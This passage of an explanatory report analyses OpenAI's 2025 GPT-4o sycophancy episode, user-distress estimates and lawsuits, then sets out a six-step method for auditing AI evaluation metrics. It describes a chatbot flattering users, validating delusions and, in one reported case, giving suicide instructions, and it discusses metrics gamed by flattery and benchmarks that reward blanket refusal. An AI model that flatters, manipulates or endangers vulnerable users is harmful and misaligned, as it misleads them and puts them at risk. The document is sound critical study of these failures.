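OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the flattery to "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gave more detail on training and testing. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about what happened inside the company.

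### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models on several scores, which it calls reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory.

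Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This can happen even if nobody alters the main signal. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the clicks give the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9. Training favors the answer with the higher weighted average:

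| Weight on main signal | Weight on clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

With these invented scores, flattery gets the top score once the clicks carry more than half the weight. OpenAI did not give its real weights in either explanation, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

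### The tests that the update passed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

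The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups to see whether people liked it. The test also measured return visits, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

OpenAI's safety tests didn't catch the flattery either. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a crime, whereas flattery is a fault in the model's answer to a user who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI also tested its models' answers to questions about suicide and health, and it measured false statements and deception, but it used the false-statement and deception results mainly to track progress.

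OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company said deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, because fewer people had used ChatGPT for it a year earlier. This hardly explains the lack of a sycophancy test, though it does explain why one was not urgent. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

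### What the expert testers noticed

Before each launch, experienced staff also chat with the new model and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said HH "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave a more specific warning. They found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it under that name in the formal tests. In that case, the people making the decision had a preference score and a complaint about tone.

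OpenAI launched the update despite a few testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, since a company that let a few people's unease block every update would release very little. But the testers were the only people OpenAI had asked to judge the model's manner against its written rules.

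### The withdrawal and the version that came back

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about the flattery. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

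By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Public mockery had exposed the flattery within a weekend, although the A/B test had missed it, perhaps because people who post screenshots look at a chatbot's answers more critically than people who click on them.

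OpenAI described the restored version, a March update called GG, as having "more balanced behavior". It was more balanced than HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

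The withdrawn update therefore can't explain most of the harm that people have since linked to ChatGPT. Altman was already receiving emails in March from people who believed the chatbot was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases are serious, but they don't show how common such crises were or how many would have happened anyway.

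### Whether anyone renamed a harm

Flattery raised the numbers that OpenAI used to choose a model, so a harm was in effect counted as a success. But there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI reclassified flattery, because the launch tests had never had a category for it as a harm. The Model Spec mentioned sycophancy and employees discussed it, but OpenAI had no metric for it.

The evidence of intent to deceive is also weaker than at Wells Fargo, where executives had calculated a more accurate ratio and kept it from investors. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had a sycophancy score for HH and withheld it. The company had a commercial reason to trust the user numbers and overruled people who objected, which was poor judgment but not concealment. It also published an unusually detailed account of its mistake within a week.

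The lack of a category is a much weaker excuse for what followed, because once OpenAI had withdrawn HH for sycophancy, it knew what to look for in GG. It accepted some flattery in GG in exchange for better math and coding. That may have been a reasonable trade for most users, but OpenAI could not have known how much it harmed vulnerable ones. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

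### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its first estimates that October, as percentages only, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table converts them into numbers of people using Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
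| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users belong to more than one group, so the total is between 1.2 million and almost 3 million people a week. "0.15%" and "1.2 million people" are the same estimate, but the percentage makes it sound much smaller.

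As with Meta's figures, the choice of denominator matters. The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because someone who mentions suicide in five of 100 messages counts as one whole user. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, so their ratio is meaningless. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

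Counting everyone who used ChatGPT that week also lowers the percentage, because it includes people who only wanted something like a recipe. If one user in 20 discussed their feelings, and all the suicidal users were among them, 0.15% of all users would be 3% of that group. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. Among people who use ChatGPT every week, the yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of being suicidal every week, and 0.15% × 52 = 7.8% if it were different people each week.

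The definitions leave out some people one might expect them to include. OpenAI's first category covers emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and the company treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal. It might therefore not count the corporate recruiter in Toronto, described in the New York Times investigation, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Emotional attachment is even harder to define, because OpenAI has to separate "healthy engagement" from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

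Detection errors could push the figures either way. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of rare cases. Suppose 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 300 other users. It has flagged 700 users, or 0.07%, which matches the published figure even though 43% of those flagged are false alarms and 100 real cases were missed.

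Even a perfect detector would count everyone who shows signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic even if they had never used it, and some may have received good advice from it. OpenAI also took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the estimates don't show what happened to users during the months of heavier flattery. To find out, OpenAI would have to apply the same definitions to conversations from the spring.

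### The claimed improvement in answers

In the same post, OpenAI reported that in real conversations, an updated GPT-5 gave responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often than an August version did. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction in undesirable answers, 39% to 52%. OpenAI didn't report the rate that remained in real conversations, so readers can't tell how many bad answers people still received.

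The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of answers. If each had called half the answers undesirable, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, for a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. FDA staff who checked the antidepressant recoding agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.84. Judging a reply to someone in distress is probably harder than deciding whether a case note describes a suicide attempt, but whether an answer counts as "undesirable" still depends heavily on who is asked.

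### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left "having done what you came for". It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. This is a better goal than engagement, and it answers part of the criticism of companion apps.

But OpenAI also said it tracks how regularly people return to ChatGPT, which it takes as a sign that they find it useful. HH, the version it had withdrawn that spring, did better on this measure than rival versions, so it would have counted as more useful.

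Some evidence links heavy use with harm. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. This doesn't prove that chatting caused the harm, since lonely people may chat more, but it means that a rise in use could be a good or a bad sign.

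OpenAI remained under pressure to increase ChatGPT's daily users. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", but the memo's goal included all daily users, whether or not their use was healthy.

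### Tests since the withdrawal

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems of behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. That October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. An automated user with a difficult script now holds long conversations with each model, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's replies that comply with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the method. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests.)

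OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports worse results for the August 2026 version of ChatGPT than for its predecessor. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

| Subject of the simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

Only the increase for self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. This is a better reason than the one it had for releasing HH, because OpenAI was looking for bad answers rather than approval. The tests are deliberately hard, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see.

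Reporting the share of replies that break the policy on emotional reliance makes the problem look smaller than reporting the share of conversations that contain such a reply. If simulated conversations had 30 replies each, and every reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the policy, 70% of conversations would contain at least one bad reply. At 1.1%, the share would be 28%. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real shares would be lower, but a user who is becoming dependent experiences the whole conversation.

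The August card has no section on sycophancy, although it covers emotional reliance, false statements and many other risks. OpenAI may run sycophancy tests without publishing them. In 2025 it said that GPT-5 had made "meaningful improvements" in reducing sycophancy, but gave no figure there. Anthropic publishes a sycophancy figure. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), its Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, a definition that might not cover a model backing down when a user pushes.

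OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of simulated conversation. But Sol's August version had scored below the older GPT-5.5 Instant, so beating Sol doesn't show that Astra does as well as GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI also renamed the metric, from "not_unsafe" in May and August to "safe" in September. Both names referred to the share of the model's messages that do not violate safety policies. The old name was clumsy but more accurate, since a reply can break no rule and still leave someone worse off. OpenAI handled another renaming well. In May it renamed the "violence" category "gore", said that the underlying test was the same, and printed older models' scores under the new name, so readers could see that the score had fallen from 0.867 to 0.703.

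### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

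The 100 referrals are relevant but only part of the record. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its final messages, gave him instructions for tying a noose. A count of referrals would not reflect those replies.

Seven more suits followed in California that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, with claims including wrongful death and negligence (Fortune, 2025). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says one of its cases joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court on February 3, 2026. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

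On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, also announced that they were suing OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Many of their claims echo those that states had just settled with Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the families' cases, whether the law can hold the developer responsible at all is still an open question, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

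## How to audit an evaluation vocabulary

OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 had no category for flattery, so an auditor who checked only the calculations would have found nothing wrong. To find a missing or misleading category, an auditor has to compare the company's labels with what happened to its users. Such an audit has six steps. Its closest model is Columbia University's blind recoding of the antidepressant trials.

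An invented chatbot developer can serve as the example. Last month it scored 10,000 conversations as "satisfied" and filed another 100 as "harmful".

### How well AI benchmarks match their names

Researchers usually compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity), and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

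*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore severity. On those benchmarks, a chatbot that insults one user in 1,000 would get the same score as one that gives one user in 1,000 instructions for suicide. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Twenty-four of those benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task could do well on them.

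Outsiders can at least inspect published benchmarks. They usually can't inspect the internal metrics that companies use to choose between versions of a model.

### Step 1: List what each metric counts

The auditors write down each metric's formula, what it includes and what it leaves out. The entry for the developer's satisfaction score might read:

| Item | "Satisfaction" |
|---|---|
| Formula | Conversations with a thumbs-up ÷ all rated conversations |
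| Includes | Adults' text conversations in the app |
| Leaves out | Unrated and deleted conversations, voice calls |
| Harms that would raise it | Flattery, false beliefs the user doesn't notice |
| Last change | In March, hearts began to count as thumbs-ups |

The exclusions often matter most. If one conversation in 100 gets a rating, a satisfaction score of 90% says nothing about the other 99.

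*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025, not the benchmark review of the same title) connects metrics to harm by distinguishing an attribute, which is an observable property, from a hazard, which is a state where that attribute leaves its safe range, and from the harm that people experience as a result. For a satisfaction metric, the attribute might be how often the chatbot agrees with users. The hazard would be agreement with a false belief, and the harm might be a patient who stops taking a medicine. If nobody at the company can name the hazard and the harm for a metric, it probably doesn't track harm.

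Rismani and colleagues sorted 791 measures of AI ethics this way. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assessed how users interact with that output (some measures fit more than one group). Most of the harm in the ChatGPT cases arose in that interaction. The team finished collecting papers in February 2024, so the balance may have shifted since.

Auditors should also work out what score a useless model would get. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall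 of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than a model that raises the alarm at every record, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Anyone who bought the higher-scoring model could have ended up with the one that can't tell them apart.

### Step 2: Trace counted cases back to source records

The auditors draw a random sample of the conversations the developer counted and read each one in full. They check that the rating in the database came from the user and that the category fits the conversation. The developer should not pick the sample or supply summaries in place of the text, because a summary such as "user received emotional support" may already relabel what happened.

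Auditors who trace counted cases can find false successes, such as a thumbs-up for a booking that never went through, but they will miss harms that the developer never counted, because those aren't in the sample.

Source records can also be incomplete. Chat logs are harder to fake than the signatures at Wells Fargo, but they include only what the user typed. If a log ends with "thanks, I'll tell my doctor I'm stopping", auditors can't tell whether the user stopped. They could ask a few consenting users what happened next.

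Privacy is the most serious objection to this step. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts without expecting an auditor to read it. Removing names helps, but a detailed story can still identify someone, and the harmful conversations are often the most detailed.

The developer can reduce the privacy risk by letting auditors read the records only on a controlled system, as GSK did with the case forms from Study 329, although this slows the work. The developer could also include only users who give permission, but a user in the middle of a delusion may be less likely to agree, which would make the sample understate the harm. A modest random sample is probably the best compromise, since reading 400 of 10,000 conversations leaves 96% private.

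### Step 3: Widen the search and recode blind

The auditors now look for harm in the conversations that the developer did not flag. Outside coders classify these conversations using definitions that the auditors wrote beforehand. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that create and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations. The case for using outsiders is therefore stronger in AI than in many fields.

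Blinding the coders is harder than it was in the drug trials. The auditors can remove the model's name and the user's rating, but a coder who regularly uses a chatbot may recognize its style. Mixing in conversations with other companies' chatbots would help, since a coder who wants to be hard on one company would then have to guess correctly each time whether the chatbot was that company's.

Suppose the coders read 400 of the 10,000 "satisfied" conversations, chosen at random, and judge 12 of them harmful. The estimate is 12 ÷ 400 = 3%, or about 300 of the 10,000. The simplest 95% confidence interval is:

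3% ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) ≈ 3% ± 1.7 percentage points

This gives a range of 1.3% to 4.7%. The formula is unreliable when there are few cases, and a standard alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 1.7% to 5.2%. On that basis, the developer scored between 170 and 520 harmful conversations as satisfied. It had filed only 100 as harmful, so even at the low end, it appears to have missed more harm than it found.

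The interval accounts for chance in sampling but not for mistakes by the coders. If they wrongly called 1% of harmless conversations harmful, about four of the 12 would be errors.

The developer may reply that the auditors have biases too. An auditor who thinks nobody should discuss their feelings with a chatbot is likely to label harmless conversations as harmful. Even careful experts disagree about categories. When pairs of reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study coded the same 46 papers, their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52.

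To answer the objection that their definitions are biased, auditors can publish them and have the coders apply the developer's definition as well. If the coders find 12 harmful conversations under the auditors' definition and 10 under the developer's, the auditors' bias hardly matters, because the developer failed by its own standard. If they find only one under the developer's definition, the dispute is about what counts as harmful, and readers should see both numbers.

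### Why 400 conversations are too few for a rare harm

A harm that affects 3% of conversations is common. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a harm occurs in 0.15% of conversations, a sample of 400 will contain 0.6 cases on average:

chance of finding none = 0.9985^400 ≈ 55%

More than half of such audits would find nothing, and the developer could truthfully announce that independent experts had found no cases. But finding zero cases in 400 is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.75%, five times the true rate. As a rule of thumb, when auditors find nothing, the upper limit of the 95% range is about 3 divided by the sample size.

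The auditors would need about 2,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one case. To estimate the rate to within 0.05 percentage points, they would need far more:

sample size = 1.96² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 23,000

This is more than the developer's 10,000 satisfied conversations, which would include only about 15 cases, so the auditors would have to combine several months of data.

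Reviewing conversations by hand would also take a lot of time. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, recommend at least three independent judgments per item and assume that each takes a minute. Judging a long conversation might take five minutes. With three five-minute judgments per conversation, 400 conversations would take 100 hours and 23,000 would take 5,750 hours, or about three years for one person working full time.

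Auditors can reduce the cost by looking harder where harm is likely. Say they have a million conversations, 1,500 of them harmful, and an automatic search flags 20,000, including 1,200 of the harmful ones. They then recode a random sample from each group:

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Recoded | Harmful cases expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,200 (6%) | 1,600 | 96 |
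| Not flagged | 980,000 | 300 (0.03%) | 5,800 | about 2 |

These 7,400 conversations give roughly the same precision as 23,000 chosen at random, provided the auditors weight each group by its share of all conversations:

(0.02 × 6%) + (0.98 × 0.03%) ≈ 0.15%

An auditor who forgot to apply the weights and divided 98 cases by 7,400 would report 1.3%, almost nine times too high. Skipping the unflagged group would save most of the work but miss 300 harmful conversations. The estimate for that group is uncertain, though, because it depends on about two cases.

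### Can an AI judge do the recoding?

AI models can judge a million conversations for less money than any human team, and developers already use them widely for this. But a model that learned from the developer's labels, or follows its written policy, will probably repeat the developer's omissions. If the policy describes agreeing with a paranoid user as "supportive", the model will label it supportive too.

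This matters less if the AI only selects which conversations people read, as in the sample above, because people then make the final decisions and also read some of the conversations the AI passed over. If the AI makes the final decisions, the auditors should test it against human coders and publish both its false positives and its false negatives.

Comparing an AI judge with another AI judge is a weaker test. Wang and colleagues found that scores from alternative AI graders correlated with the original scores at 0.97 and 0.98 on two safety tests, but agreement was only 0.69 on how often agents refused harmful tasks. Even a correlation of 0.98 shows only that two judges rank the models alike, and both could still pass the same harmful answers.

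### Step 4: Compare the labels in both directions

The auditors also recode the 100 conversations that the developer had filed as harmful and put all 500 results in one table.

| Developer's label | Outsiders: harmful | Outsiders: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (all 100) | 70 | 30 |
| Satisfied (400 of 10,000) | 12 | 388 |

The two sides agree on 458 of 500 conversations, or 92%, with a kappa of 0.72. But the auditors read every "harmful" conversation and only one in 25 of the others. Scaling up to all 10,100 conversations changes the bottom row to 300 and 9,700. Agreement rises to 97% and kappa falls to 0.29, even though no labels have changed. Kappa falls because harm is rare in the full set. Two coders who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement.

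A single kappa can therefore mislead in either direction, so auditors should publish the table with it. Here the table shows that the developer missed about 300 harmful conversations and wrongly classified 30 harmless ones as harmful. An audit should report both errors, because mentioning only the 300 would be as selective as the developer's own reporting.

Burnat and Davidson argue that an average can also mislead because a company that knows where coders disagree can steer users toward that kind of content. Even a kappa of 0.82 would then be a poor guide to what users see. They recommend measuring the error rate for each item as well as for the whole set.

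### Finding one harm under two names

Text embeddings can help auditors decide which categories to compare. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two lists are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

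Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used embeddings to search for jingle and jangle fallacies in 459 personality scales. A scale is a set of statements, such as "warm up quickly to others", that together measure one trait. For each scale, they averaged the embeddings of its statements to represent its content, and they embedded its name separately. They then compared every pair of scales:

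| Candidate fallacy | Similarity of names | Similarity of content | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jangle (two names, one thing) | Below 0.25 | Above 0.64 | 164 |
| Jingle (one name, two things) | Above 0.50 | Below 0.37 | 340 |

In one jangle, a "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale both used questions about how confident people felt about themselves. In one jingle, two "orderliness" scales measured different things, tidiness and routine.

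An auditor could treat a company's categories as the scales and its case notes as the statements. In GSK's data, a note reading "suicide attempt" would probably have been far in meaning from the notes about mood swings in the same "emotional lability" category, so the auditor would have known where to start reading. The company could run the comparison on its own computers, and outsiders wouldn't have to read private records until the software had flagged something suspicious.

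The results are only leads. Wulff and Mata call their thresholds arbitrary, and derived them by assuming that the scales cover between five and 100 distinct traits. The model also predicted how people's answers would correlate on scales outside its training data. Those predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the real figures, which is useful but far from perfect.

Embeddings also depend on wording, so relabeling changes them. *What are we really measuring?*, a critique of psychological scales, warns that two sets of statements can look like separate traits just because they use different vocabularies. If every agent at the heater company typed "discomfort" for a burn, the software would classify those reports as a different kind of event from burns. According to *Beyond redundancy*, researchers have paid less attention to jingles than to jangles because standard statistics detect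 overlap more easily. Auditors should therefore check by hand any category that has kept its name while its definition changed.

### Step 5: Check success against a separate measure of harm

The auditors next test whether the success metric rises along with harm. They need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the same clicks as the metric, because users often approve of harms they haven't noticed. The blind recoding provides one, and a survey of users a week later could provide another.

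Suppose an update raises satisfaction from 80% to 85%, while harmful conversations rise from four to 12 in samples of 400. One would expect this pattern if the developer were counting harm as success. But if the update had not affected harm, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the auditors should recode more conversations before they accuse anyone.

A metric called "safety" needs a further check, because it may only measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of 12 ability tests, including math and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. They ranked about two dozen chat models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

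| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. Roughly half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and describe it as a jangle. They also found that two common measures of "calibration", meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 96% and 20%, which amounts to a jingle.

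A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models know more about drug interactions, their users are safer, but the developer can't cite the score as evidence that its safety work succeeded. A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would correlate weakly with capability too.

Their models are long out of date, and later studies of how models behave have found weaker links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety. Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge did worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the team expanded the set to 40. These results fit Ren and colleagues'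 tentative distinction between tests of a model's knowledge, which track capability, and tests of how it tends to behave, which often don't.

Comparisons between benchmarks are especially unreliable when they cover few models. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished across 18 (+0.02). They also found that benchmarks meant to measure safety can rank the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of the 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good score may partly reflect a lack of ability.

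### Step 6: Recompute old periods after every change of definition

Imagine that in June the developer decides to call a conversation harmful only if the user says they were hurt. The auditors apply both definitions to both months:

| Month | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| May | 370 | 120 |
| June | 400 | 130 |

A chart that switched definitions in June would show a fall from 370 to 130, or 65%. Under either definition, harm rose by about 8%. The new definition may be defensible, but the developer can't use it to claim an improvement.

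Recomputing requires old records, which companies often delete, sometimes for good privacy reasons. A developer could keep a small random sample in protected storage. If the old records are gone, it can apply both definitions for several months so readers can see how much difference the change makes.

Definitions can also change without anyone rewriting them. When a developer replaces the AI model that classifies its conversations, the categories keep their names but may cover different cases. To detect this, auditors can keep a fixed set of human-labeled conversations and run each new classifier on it. If the old classifier flagged 80 of these conversations and the new one flags 60, a similar fall in the published figures is probably not a real improvement.

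Comparing two periods also takes larger samples than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a harm had doubled from 0.15% to 0.30% of conversations, the auditors would need about 16,000 randomly chosen conversations from each period.

### A metric that resists changes of wording

A company that knows how auditors score it can improve its score without relabeling or reducing harm, which is a Goodhart problem. Burnat and Davidson study a social media platform that can show the same harmful post with different captions, thumbnails or phrasing. An automatic detector gives each version a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the regulator limits the average score of what users see. The platform can meet the limit by showing whichever version the detector scores lowest, while users see just as much harm.

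Their solution is to group versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. If a hateful post scores 0.85 in one wording and 0.10 in another, both count as 0.85, and rewording gains the platform nothing. They tested this on an invented catalog of four harmless posts and three harmful ones, with a platform that always picks the most profitable mix the regulator allows:

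| Highest average score allowed | Harmful share, versions scored separately | Harmful share, highest score in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

Using each group's average score instead would also remove the incentive to reword, but it would let through 14.6% harmful content at a limit of 0.20, because the low scores pull the average down.

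They also prove an upper limit on the harm that can get through, whatever the platform does:

harmful share ≤ average score ÷ lowest group score among harmful groups + labeling error

The lowest-scoring harmful group in the catalog gets 0.85, so if the labels are right, a limit of 0.20 guarantees that at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 24% of views are harmful. But if the detector gives every version of some harmful post a score of 0.05 or less, the formula's upper bound is at least 400%, which guarantees nothing. Auditors would have to find such groups and report them separately.

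The same approach could work for chatbots. If a developer trained its model to stop saying "you're a genius" but the model switched to "few people would have seen this", an auditor could put both replies in one group and score them the same way. Someone would have to decide which replies belong together, though, and too broad a group would penalize honest praise.

Burnat and Davidson haven't tried the method on a real platform, and they explicitly leave out the case where someone changes the labels that mark which groups are harmful. If the platform persuaded the auditor to file the hateful post under "heated debate", it would count as harmless in every wording, and the proof would no longer limit what users see. Outsiders would still have to read the posts and classify them blind to catch that.

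## What regulators can require companies to disclose about their metrics

An auditor following the steps in the previous section needs each metric's formula, a history of changes to it, and the source records. Companies rarely disclose these unless they have to. The table shows how much of this information six sets of rules cover. Five come from US or EU authorities with legal powers, and the sixth, the White House timetable, is voluntary.

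| Rule | Definition of the metric | Changes to the definition | Source records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC guidance (2020) | Published, if material | Published, if material | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Regulators and auditors can ask | Regulators and auditors can ask | Regulators, auditors and approved researchers can ask |
| EU AI Act | In documents the regulator can request | In the same documents, which must stay current | Mainly for serious incidents |
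| California's SB 243 | Partly fixed by law, partly up to the company | No | No |
| FTC orders (2025) | The FTC can demand it | The FTC can demand them | The FTC can demand them |
| White House timetable (2026) | No | No | Depends on the auditor's contract |

### The SEC's guidance for public companies

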